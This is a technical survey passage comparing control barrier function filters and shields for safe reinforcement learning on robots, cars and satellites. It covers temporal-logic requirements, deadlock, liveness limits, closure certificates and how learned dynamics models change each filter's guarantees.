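A barrier h(x) gives each state a single value. Suppose a robot must not enter B if it has been in A. When it stands at the entrance to B, its position and speed are the same whether or not it has been in A, so h has the same value in both cases. A single barrier could enforce the rule by always keeping the robot out of B, or out of A, but either choice forbids harmless routes.

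Adding the missing information to the state solves this. Let the mode q be 0 until the robot enters A and 1 from then on. The requirement is then never to be in B while q = 1, which again means staying in a set. For the valve that has to stay open for three seconds, the extra state is a timer. An algorithm can translate any LTL safety requirement into a finite automaton that supplies the necessary memory. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) treats requirements on the differences between successive values of a signal, for which a bounded record of recent values is enough.

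### A then B with a shield

Suppose one lane passes through region A, 6 to 9 metres from the start, and then enters region B, which begins at 10 metres. Another lane reaches B without passing through A. In a simple finite model of the first lane, the robot occupies whole-metre positions and has a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 m/s. In each one-second step, it changes its speed by at most 1 m/s and then moves at the new speed.

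The shield begins by marking every state in B with q = 1. It then marks the states from which the robot can no longer avoid B:

- At 9 metres and 2 or 3 m/s, the robot reaches B in the next step even if it slows down.
- At 8 metres and 3 m/s, it can slow to 2 m/s but still reaches 10 metres.
- At 7 metres and 3 m/s, it can slow to 2 m/s but then arrives at 9 metres with that speed, which is a marked state.

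Consider a robot at 5 metres and 3 m/s that has not yet entered A. If it keeps its speed, it reaches 8 metres, which is inside A, and the mode changes to 1 in a marked state. The shield therefore makes the robot slow down before it enters A, although the requirement does not mention speed. Because the search covers both modes together, it finds this restriction without the engineer's help.

The model has only 88 states, for 11 positions, 4 speeds and 2 modes. A robot moving in a plane has two position and two velocity coordinates, and a grid with 100 values for each has 10⁸ states per mode. A guarantee for the real robot also requires a conservative model, in which each action can lead to any grid cell that the robot might reach. A coarse grid keeps this model small but makes the shield block more actions. The engineer can leave out variables that do not matter to the requirement.

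Some shields handle requirements over continuous states and actions without the grid. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) present one in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They verify in advance that the shield can find a safe action in every state, even for requirements that depend on what happened earlier, such as not going round in loops.

### A then B with two barriers

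For the continuous version, let p be the robot's position, v its speed towards B, and 1 m/s² its strongest braking. Once the robot has been in A, the filter uses

h₁ = 10 − p − v²/2,

which is the distance that would remain to B after an emergency stop. At the boundary of this safe set the filter commands full braking, so h₁ is a valid barrier for these brakes.

But a barrier protects a machine only if the machine starts in the barrier's safe set. If the robot enters A at 6 metres and 3 m/s, then h₁ = 10 − 6 − 4.5 = −0.5, and it will end up at least half a metre inside B. Switching barriers on entry therefore works only if the state is already safe for the next mode. Here, h₁ must be at least zero when the robot crosses into A, which limits its entry speed to √8, or 2.83 m/s.

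The barrier for the first mode has to enforce that limit. A robot at position p can slow to 2.83 m/s before it reaches A if v² ≤ 8 + 2(6 − p), which is equivalent to h₁ ≥ 0. The filter should therefore use h₁ from the start in this lane, but the filter needs no barrier in the lane that bypasses A until the robot turns towards A.

Errors in the model affect this handover. If the brakes can deliver only 0.8 m/s², the entry limit falls to 2.53 m/s, and a robot that enters at 2.8 m/s before learning this cannot brake in time. The two modes can share one learned model because the robot's dynamics stay the same when the requirement changes.

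*Learning Piecewise Residuals of Control Barrier Functions for Safety of Switching Systems* (Aali and Liu, 2024) covers the opposite case, where the dynamics change and the requirement stays the same. The method fits a separate GP in each region of the state space and uses the results in an SOCP filter. It would suit the car that loses engine braking when it changes gear at 21 m/s, provided the engineer knows where the change happens and has data from both sides of it.

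### Barriers selected by an automaton

*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) automates the choice of barriers. The method translates a task into an automaton with trap states, from which the task can no longer succeed. In each automaton state, the filter activates barriers that prevent moves leading to a trap state. For example, if a robot has to visit C before A or B, the filter keeps it out of A and B until it has reached C. The automaton also supplies the reward for reinforcement learning and the goals for a controller that guides exploration.

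Li and Belta do not state a handover condition. Their test task does not need one, because each switch only removes constraints, so any state that was safe before the switch stays safe after it. "After A, never B" adds a constraint at the switch. So does "after A, avoid B until you reach C", which their logic can express.

The method was tested on a simulated robot that had known dynamics and had to visit goals while staying in a channel. With the barriers on, the robot never left the channel during training. Two moving obstacles had unknown dynamics, so the barriers did not cover them, and the policy had to learn from its reward to avoid them.

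### Deadlines as shrinking sets

A deadline requires a clock, which a barrier can include by depending on time as well as state. The condition for a time-varying barrier b(x, t) is

(∂b/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)u) + ∂b/∂t ≥ −α(b).

Lindemann and Dimarogonas, in *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, give the example of a robot that starts 10 units from a point and must come within 5 units of it at some time between 5 and 15 seconds. They use

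b = 10 − t/3 − distance.

The safe set is a circle whose radius shrinks from 10 to 5 over 15 seconds. If the robot stays inside the circle, it meets the deadline.

This works only if the robot can keep up with the shrinking set. If its top speed is 1 m/s and it has to come within 1 metre of the charger in the 20 seconds after a low-battery signal, it must be within 21 metres when the signal arrives. If the signal can come at any time, the robot must always stay within 21 metres. Lindemann and Dimarogonas avoid this problem by assuming unlimited inputs that can push the state in every direction.

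Their method covers a fragment of STL: "always", "eventually" and "until", applied to conditions joined by "and". It excludes "or" and nested operators such as G F[0,20]. To combine several barriers, they use a smooth minimum like the one in Gutierrez and Hoagg's robot simulation,

b = −ln Σ exp(−bᵢ),

which can be noticeably lower than the smallest bᵢ. If two barriers both equal 0.5, the combined value is −0.19, so the filter treats a safe state as unsafe. They also drop each barrier when its deadline has passed, because otherwise a robot could never leave its first target to reach a distant second one. Dropping a barrier can only enlarge the safe set, which makes these handovers safe.

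Later methods remove some of these restrictions. *Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications* (Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas, 2023) handles nested operators by breaking a formula into a tree. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Input Constraints* (Jagabathula and Jagtap, 2025) trains neural networks to find time-varying barriers that respect input limits, again for a fragment of STL. *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a backup controller to construct the time-varying set during operation.

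Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, cover all of STL over a finite period. They search for a tube, a ball whose centre and radius change over time, such that every trajectory inside it satisfies the formula. The tube defines a time-varying barrier. They check the formula at sampled points and use Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the points in between, so the number of samples grows quickly with the number of state variables. The tube also fixes in advance how the requirement will be met. If the formula allows either of two chargers, the tube leads to one of them, even if the other later becomes more convenient. Keeping the machine in the tube still requires a valid barrier for its dynamics and inputs.

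### Deadlines during reinforcement learning

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) enforce STL tasks while a policy trains, in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*. Their barrier measures spare time. For a single target it is

b = time left − (distance + target's top speed × time left)/(robot's top speed − largest disturbance).

Suppose the robot is 12 metres from the charger with 20 seconds left, its top speed is 1 m/s and the wind can push it at up to 0.2 m/s. If the charger is fixed, the robot has 20 − 12/0.8 = 5 seconds to spare. If the charger can move at 0.1 m/s, the robot has 2.5 seconds to spare. For several targets, the method chooses an order in which to visit them and subtracts the worst-case travel time between targets.

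The disturbance bound is known and fixed, but a learned bound would fit into the same formula. With the fixed charger, reducing the bound from 0.2 to 0.05 m/s would give the robot 2.4 more seconds for its main task.

In simulation, a robot had to visit either of two moving chargers in every window of 90 time steps. It met this requirement in 99.56 percent of cases during training. On a harder task, with two randomly moving targets and a charger, the rate was 95.2 percent. Yüksel and colleagues explain that the filter uses slack when the robot's speed limit prevents it from meeting the condition, and that most failures were short delays. Their theorem limits the delay to ε/γ, where ε is the slack, but does not limit ε in advance. Even a short delay can matter on some tasks, for example if the robot's battery runs out just before it reaches the charger.

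The robot in these tests can move in any direction, and its velocity matches the command except for the disturbance. A car that has to turn around first would need a different travel-time estimate.

### "Or" and the choice of a side

For "reach charger 1 or charger 2", the natural barrier is the larger of the two individual barriers. If a smooth approximation replaces this maximum, the two barriers' gradients cancel halfway between the chargers, because one barrier rises as the robot moves left and the other rises as it moves right. The combined gradient then gives the filter no useful direction while the deadline approaches.

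*Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2022) keeps the exact maximum and solves a separate small optimization problem for each alternative. Moving either way from the midpoint then counts as progress. The barrier's value may jump as time passes, but only upward, so a safe state stays safe. The paper's assumptions exclude tasks that require prediction.

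Li and Belta's rule for "or" seems to contain a mistake. As printed, it selects the alternative that the robot currently satisfies least. A filter that enforces this alternative effectively treats "or" as "and", even though enforcing the best-satisfied alternative would be enough.

A filter may also need to look ahead when the safe set has two separate parts. Lindemann and Dimarogonas describe a set in which one part shrinks to nothing while the other remains. The set is never empty, but a robot in the shrinking part has no safe path to the other. This can happen when a robot chooses between two gaps and a door is about to close one of them. The filter has to choose the right gap before the two separate, when a barrier based only on the current distance to the walls still gives a safe value.

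### Deadlock

Even a fixed obstacle can stop a filtered robot permanently. Suppose a robot that controls its velocity directly starts 2 metres from the centre of a round pillar with a 1-metre radius. Its goal is directly behind the pillar, and the controller always commands 1 m/s towards it. With h equal to the distance from the pillar's surface and γ = 1, the filter limits the robot's approach speed to h. The smallest correction points straight back, so the robot never gets a sideways command. After 5 seconds it is 7 mm from the pillar and almost stationary.

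A small sideways push would free this robot, because the command towards the goal would then have a component along the surface. A wide flat wall is worse, because the robot slides along it to the point nearest the goal, stops there, and returns if pushed sideways.

This happened in Li and Belta's simulation, where the guiding controller sent the robot to the nearest goal, which was outside the channel, and the barrier held it at the channel's edge. A policy trained with both the barrier and the guiding controller learned to turn away near the edge and go to another goal inside the channel. Policies trained without the barrier were more likely to get stuck when it was turned on for evaluation, because some had learned routes outside the channel.

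Deadlock does not violate the safety requirement, since a robot that stands still in front of a pillar is safe. Reaching the goal is a separate requirement. The engineer can add a deadline for it or give the filter a planned route around one side of the obstacle. Shields can also cause deadlock if standing still is always allowed.

### Why blocking actions cannot enforce liveness

Suppose a robot must keep returning to base. As long as it can still get back, moving one more step away does not make this requirement impossible to meet. A shield that blocks only actions that would make it impossible will therefore allow every such step, and the robot may never return.

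*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that its shield allows exactly the actions that keep the system in the winning region, the set of states from which it can still satisfy its requirement. This rule preserves the ability to return to base but does not force the policy to return. *Runtime Consultants* (2025) describes shield synthesis as fundamentally limited to safety properties. An engineer can replace "keep returning" with the stricter requirement "return at least every 10 minutes", which a shield can enforce.

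*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) enforces liveness by changing the probabilities of actions as well as blocking some of them. Its shield makes a trained policy more likely to choose actions that lead to progress, and the user can adjust the strength of this bias during operation. Suppose the shield gives the robot at least a 1 percent chance of heading back to base each time it passes a junction. The chance that it has not done so after 300 passes is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. This chance goes to zero as the passes continue, so the robot returns with probability 1, but without any deadline.

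The method requires a known finite graph of possible transitions, but not their probabilities. Anand and colleagues also prove that a weak enough bias barely reduces the reward if the robot can reach any state in the winning region from any other. They tested the shield on a simulated robot in a grid world, where users could add walls and goals during the run.

### Certificates for liveness

A certificate can also prove liveness for a continuous system. *Closure Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023) covers the ω-regular properties, which are those a finite automaton can check on infinite sequences and include everything LTL can express. The proof starts from the negation of the requirement. If the requirement is to keep returning to base, the negation is "from some time on, never at base". An automaton accepts this behaviour if it visits certain states infinitely often, so it is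 enough to show that the automaton visits those states only finitely often.

Earlier methods used barriers to show that the automaton never visits these accepting states. For this requirement, such a proof would work only for a robot that never leaves base, because the automaton enters an accepting state as soon as the robot leaves, since it might never return.

A closure certificate is a function T(x, y) of two states that is at least zero whenever the system can get from x to y. It satisfies three conditions:

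1. T(x, x⁺) ≥ 0, where x⁺ is the state that follows x.
2. If T(x⁺, y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.
3. Along any trajectory from a starting state x₀, T(x₀, y) falls by at least ξ > 0 from one visit to the accepting states to the next.

T is bounded and cannot be negative at any state the system reaches, so the visits must end. If T is at most 10 and ξ = 1, there can be at most 11 visits. For the robot, T could count the steps left until it next returns to base.

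Using pairs of states doubles the number of variables. For a system with six state variables and a certificate of degree 4, the basic matrix in the sum-of-squares search is 28 × 28 for a barrier and 91 × 91 for a closure certificate. The search also needs a separate function for each pair of automaton states, and the number of automaton states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. However, a closure certificate can be much simpler than a barrier. For any degree d, Murali and colleagues construct a safe system that has no polynomial barrier of degree d but has a linear closure certificate.

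These certificates verify a system whose behaviour is already fixed. *Control Closure Certificates* (Murali, Oumer and Zamani, 2025) extends them to controller design, using a known discrete-time model. Because a suitable certificate may still not exist in the chosen class of functions, *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* and *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (both Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) combine several functions. For unknown dynamics, Samari and colleagues describe a 2024 method that trains a neural network as a closure certificate from data. This method is closer to the certificates in the previous section than to a filter that adapts during operation.

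### Logical and computational limits

Unbounded liveness is the only requirement in the opening table that neither barriers nor shields can enforce by blocking actions. The limit is logical, so more memory or computing power does not remove it. Overcoming it requires a deadline, a bias towards progress or a controller designed to make progress.

The limit on memory is also logical, but it applies only to filters that use the physical state alone. A barrier filter that also tracks a mode or a clock can in principle enforce the same safety requirements as a shield, because for each mode and time there is a set of states from which the machine can still meet the requirement, and some function is positive inside that set and negative outside it. Das and colleagues similarly attribute the main limitation for STL to the lack of a general method for constructing barriers, not to barriers themselves.

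A shield computes the safe set exactly for a finite model, including the handovers between modes, but the model grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A barrier designer can avoid building a finite model by choosing a form for the barrier function h, such as a polynomial or a neural network. If the search for h fails, the designer cannot tell whether the requirement is impossible or the form was too simple.

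## How the two kinds of filter respond to a learned model

A barrier filter's safe set corresponds to a shield's winning region, the set of states from which the shield can always prevent a violation. The barrier condition limits the inputs at each state, as the shield's list of allowed actions does. When the controller proposes an input outside the limit, a barrier filter applies the nearest permitted one. "Nearest" often has no meaning for discrete actions such as opening a valve, so Alshiekh and colleagues let the shield substitute any safe action, or the safe one that the learner ranks highest.

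An engineer usually defines a barrier filter's safe set by choosing h before the machine runs, so a better model leaves that set unchanged. A shield's safe set is the winning region, which an algorithm computes from the model, so a better model can change it.

### The car in bins

For a shield, suppose the following car's speed and gap are whole numbers and the car acts once per second. The front car still drives at 14 m/s, and the gap must stay at least 1.8 times the following car's speed. The following car can hold its speed, brake gently to lose 1 m/s, or brake hard, which normally takes off 2 m/s but sometimes only 1 m/s. It then drives at its new speed for the rest of the second.

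From 20 m/s, weak braking takes the car through 19, 18, 17 and 16 m/s. In those four seconds h falls by 3.2, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.2 metres before it starts to rise. The car therefore needs 6.8 metres to spare, or a gap of 43 metres after rounding up. The same calculation gives the edge of the winning region at other speeds:

| Speed | Smallest safe gap if hard braking may be weak | Smallest safe gap if it never is |
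|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | 34 m | 33 m |
| 20 m/s | 43 m | 37 m |
| 22 m/s | 56 m | 43 m |
| 24 m/s | 73 m | 51 m |

At 20 m/s and a distance of 40 metres, a shield that has to account for weak braking cannot guarantee that any action is safe. If hard braking is reliable, the shield permits gentle or hard braking but blocks holding speed. Gentle braking lowers h from 4 to 0.8 metres in one second. A barrier filter with γ = 1 would block it, because h must still be at least 4e⁻¹, or 1.47 metres, after that second. The shield has no γ and checks only whether the car can still recover.

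### One new measurement

In the earlier example, one reading at 20 m/s changed the mean and the margin but not h, which moved the barrier filter's limit from −3.11 to −1.81 m/s². Adding a reading to a GP with 100 points takes about a microsecond on the processor assumed earlier.

In a shield, a change to one transition can affect states far away from it. Whether a car is safe at 24 m/s depends on how well it will brake at 22 and 20 m/s, so the algorithm has to repeat its backward search after a change. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) covers machines that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. Its cruise-control shield with about 1.5 million bins took between 13 and 36 minutes to compute, depending on the number of simulations run from each bin.

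Building the finite model may take most of the time. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) learn the dynamics with a GP whose kernel contains a neural network, then calculate which bins the machine can reach from each bin. For a system with two state variables, this took 966 seconds and computing the shield took 0.3 seconds. For a satellite with six, this took 17 hours and the shield took 273 seconds. A new reading changes the GP mainly near that reading, so a program could in principle update only the nearby bins, but it would still have to search for the winning region again.

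The search also helps if the brakes turn out to be weaker than expected, because the recomputed shield requires a longer gap, whereas a barrier filter keeps an h that may no longer be valid. However, the correction comes too late if the new winning region excludes the car's current state.

The roles can also be reversed. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, prove a shield safe once, for every value of certain bounds, and only tighten the bounds during operation. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. Its true acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, the train can count on a deceleration of at least

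(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

With B = 1 m/s² and bounds of 0.8 and 0.2, the deceleration is 0.6 m/s², and the train needs 750 metres to stop from 30 m/s. Bounds of 0.95 and 0.05 reduce the distance to 500 metres without a new search. The proof requires that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. By contrast, an engineer who computes a barrier from the dynamics, for example from a backup manoeuvre, may need to recompute it when the dynamics model changes.

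### How many visits a shield needs

No amount of data can show that a hard stop will never produce weak braking. After 100 hard stops without weak braking, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its probability is still about 3 percent. Shields that learn from random outcomes therefore usually estimate probabilities and accept a small risk. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not.

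One of their estimators uses Hoeffding's inequality. After n visits to a state-action pair, the true probability of an outcome lies within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the observed frequency, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 percent confidence, 100 visits give ±0.136, and ±0.01 takes about 18,400 visits. The formula printed in the paper lacks the square root, which would make the interval after 100 visits about seven times too narrow.

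In the car example, suppose the car brakes hard at 20 m/s and 40 metres. If braking is weak, it reaches 19 m/s and 35 metres, where a second weak outcome breaks the rule. If either attempt works, continued hard braking keeps the car safe. With a 10 percent chance of weak braking each time, the risk of breaking the rule is 1 percent. But if the data contain 10 weak outcomes in 100 visits to each of the two states, the upper limit on the chance of weak braking is 0.236 in each state, and the worst-case risk is 5.6 percent, which is too high for a shield with a 5 percent limit. At the same frequency of weak outcomes, about 121 visits to each state would bring the worst case below 5 percent.

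Each combination of speed and gap needs its own visits. With speeds from 14 to 30 m/s and gaps from 1 to 100 metres, there are 1,700 states in which the car might brake hard. At one visit per second, 100 visits to each would take 47 hours, and 18,400 visits to each would take about a year. After 100 visits to each state, the union bound widens the intervals from ±0.136 to ±0.24 so that all 1,700 hold at once with 95 percent confidence.

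A GP uses data from one state to make predictions at nearby states. With the car's kernel, one reading at 19 m/s and one at 21 m/s reduce the standard deviation at 20 m/s from 1 to 0.19. If both readings are 0.5, the limit at 20 m/s and 40 metres moves from −3.11 to −2.04 m/s², although the car has never taken a reading at that speed.

These sample counts are not directly comparable, because each reading from the car's sensor gives a fixed residual to within about 0.1 m/s², while each visit shows only one outcome of a random event. The GP also assumes that the residual is smooth, which is false at the 21 m/s gear change, whereas separate bins would keep data from the two sides of the change apart.

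Shields can also share data across states. An engineer who knows that the gap does not affect the brakes can pool the data from all visits at the same speed, whatever the gap. Reed and Lahijanian's shield shares data through its GP, so it makes a similar smoothness assumption. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) builds its model from observed sequences of actions and outcomes, and merges states that appear to behave alike. The shield can then block an action the agent has never tried because a similar action went wrong.

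### Actions the shield never learns about

A pessimistic shield may block an action because it has little data about that action, and the block then prevents it from collecting more. Barrier filters have a similar problem when a cruising car collects no data about its brakes. In a 2026 paper, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take a random action in 5 percent of training steps without a check by the shield. These actions provide the missing data, but the agent has no protection while it takes them. When the random actions were limited to those the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of five simulated environments. Waga and colleagues also let the agent try new actions, unless a similar action has already caused trouble.

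Updating the shield more often made policies less safe in one environment tested by Brorholt and colleagues and safer in another. In the first, where the agent had to circle a predator, recomputing the shield every 250 episodes produced policies that were unsafe in 9.7 percent of episodes. Recomputing it every 1,500 episodes reduced this to 3.7 percent and increased the reward. In the second, near a gravity well, the less frequent updates also increased the reward but raised the share of unsafe episodes from 0 to 3.5 percent.

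### Two kinds of probability

A machine can become unsafe because its learned model is wrong, but random variation in its motion can also make it unsafe even when the model is correct. Capone and colleagues guarantee safety for all time with probability at least 1 − δ, but the guarantee covers only errors in the learned model, because the motion in their model is deterministic.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) states the two probabilities separately. With a chosen confidence, the true MDP lies in a learned set of models, and under every model in the set the machine violates the requirement with probability at most p. Suppose the confidence is 95 percent and p is 1 percent. If the learned set contains the true MDP, it does so for every run, but the 1 percent risk applies to each run separately, so 100 independent runs have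 up to a 63 percent chance of at least one violation. Reed and Lahijanian combine the two probabilities by multiplying the confidence in their error bound into the transition probabilities, so their 5 percent limit covers both sources of risk.

The time covered by the guarantee matters too. Brorholt and colleagues (2026) limit the risk over a fixed number of steps, counted afresh from each state. In one environment, the agent had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield covered 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe, compared with none when it covered 100 steps.

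Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit risk over the whole run by keeping a violation budget. Suppose the chance of weak braking is at most 20 percent. If a car at 20 m/s and 40 metres tries to brake hard and the first attempt is weak, it reaches 19 m/s and 35 metres, where the risk is 20 percent. The risk of braking hard at the start is therefore at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, which is within a 5 percent budget. Their shield can reserve a 20 percent budget for the weak-braking branch because the car enters it at most one time in five. A shield that applies a fresh 5 percent limit on that branch finds no acceptable action. In that case, the shield in the 2026 paper by Brorholt and colleagues allows only the actions closest to the safest one.

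A shield with a conservative model that lists every possible outcome, like that of Alshiekh and colleagues, makes safety certain for all time. A barrier filter's guarantee for a machine with random motion may cover only a limited number of steps, as in the humanoid trials with SHIELD. Reed and Lahijanian point out that no controller can keep a machine in a bounded region forever if the random disturbances are unlimited, so they assume bounded noise. Even so, their program found no safe action when required to keep the satellite safe for all time. When they required safety for only the next two one-minute steps, it could guarantee safety from 59.6 percent of the bins. With the shield, all 1,000 simulated satellites survived ten orbits, although the guarantee covered only two minutes at a time.

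### The caution that remains after learning

Data can shrink a barrier filter's margin, but the filter still blocks the safe behaviour that h and γ exclude. Data also narrows a shield's transition intervals, but its bins stay the same size. If the real car's speed and gap vary continuously, h can differ by almost 2.8 metres within a bin that spans 1 m/s of speed and 1 metre of gap, and the shield has to allow for the worst state in the bin.

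Smaller bins reduce this loss but need more computation and data. In the 2023 cruise-control example, Brorholt and colleagues found that a shield with bins of width 1 classified even the starting state as unsafe. Halving the width solved the problem but produced about eight times as many bins. If a shield estimates each bin separately, halving the bin width in two dimensions also leaves each bin with a quarter of the visits, which doubles the width of its Hoeffding intervals.

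### When the model is wrong

The earlier e/γ limit implies that if the car decelerates by 1 m/s² less than a barrier filter with γ = 1 expects, the gap ends up at most 1.8 metres too short. If a shield that has wrongly ruled out weak braking lets the binned car reach 20 m/s with a gap of 37 metres, and every hard stop is then weak, the gap ends up 5.8 metres too short.

This comparison favours the barrier filter because it assumes that the car can brake harder when h falls, whereas the binned car is already braking as hard as it can. A barrier filter that is already braking at its limit can fail just as badly, and a shield may recover if a stronger action is still available. The outcome also depends on what the shield does after the error. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, behaviour that contradicts the model counts as a win for the shield, which then allows every action. The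 barrier condition continues to push the machine back when h is negative.

A shield can also miss a transition that was never sampled. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues built shields for a bouncing ball by simulating it from a few points in each bin of the state space. At the larger of two bin sizes, they found an unsafe run when they sampled two points per dimension, but none in a million test runs when they sampled four. At the smaller bin size, building the shield with four points per dimension took 19 minutes, compared with 41 hours for a method that covers every possible transition.

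None of these papers tests a barrier filter and a shield on the same machine with the same data. Cheng and colleagues call their barrier filter "akin to shielded RL" but compare it only with unfiltered learning. Reed and Lahijanian discuss barrier methods but do not test one. The comparison therefore rests on how the methods work and on separate experiments:

| | Barrier filter | Shield | Exceptions |
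|---|---|---|---|
| New measurement | Changes the mean and margin, keeps h | Changes transition estimates, requires a new winning region | Shields proved for all parameter values; barriers computed from the dynamics |
| Use of data | Shared between nearby states | Separate for each state-action pair | Shields that use a GP or merge states |
| Guarantee | Probability that the model bound holds, for all time | Also the probability of a bad outcome, sometimes for limited steps | Barrier filters for random motion; shields that list every outcome |
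| Caution left after learning | Choice of h and γ | Bin size | Shields without bins |
| Small model error | Usually a short excursion | Possibly no safe action | Barrier filters at their input limits; shields with stronger actions in reserve |
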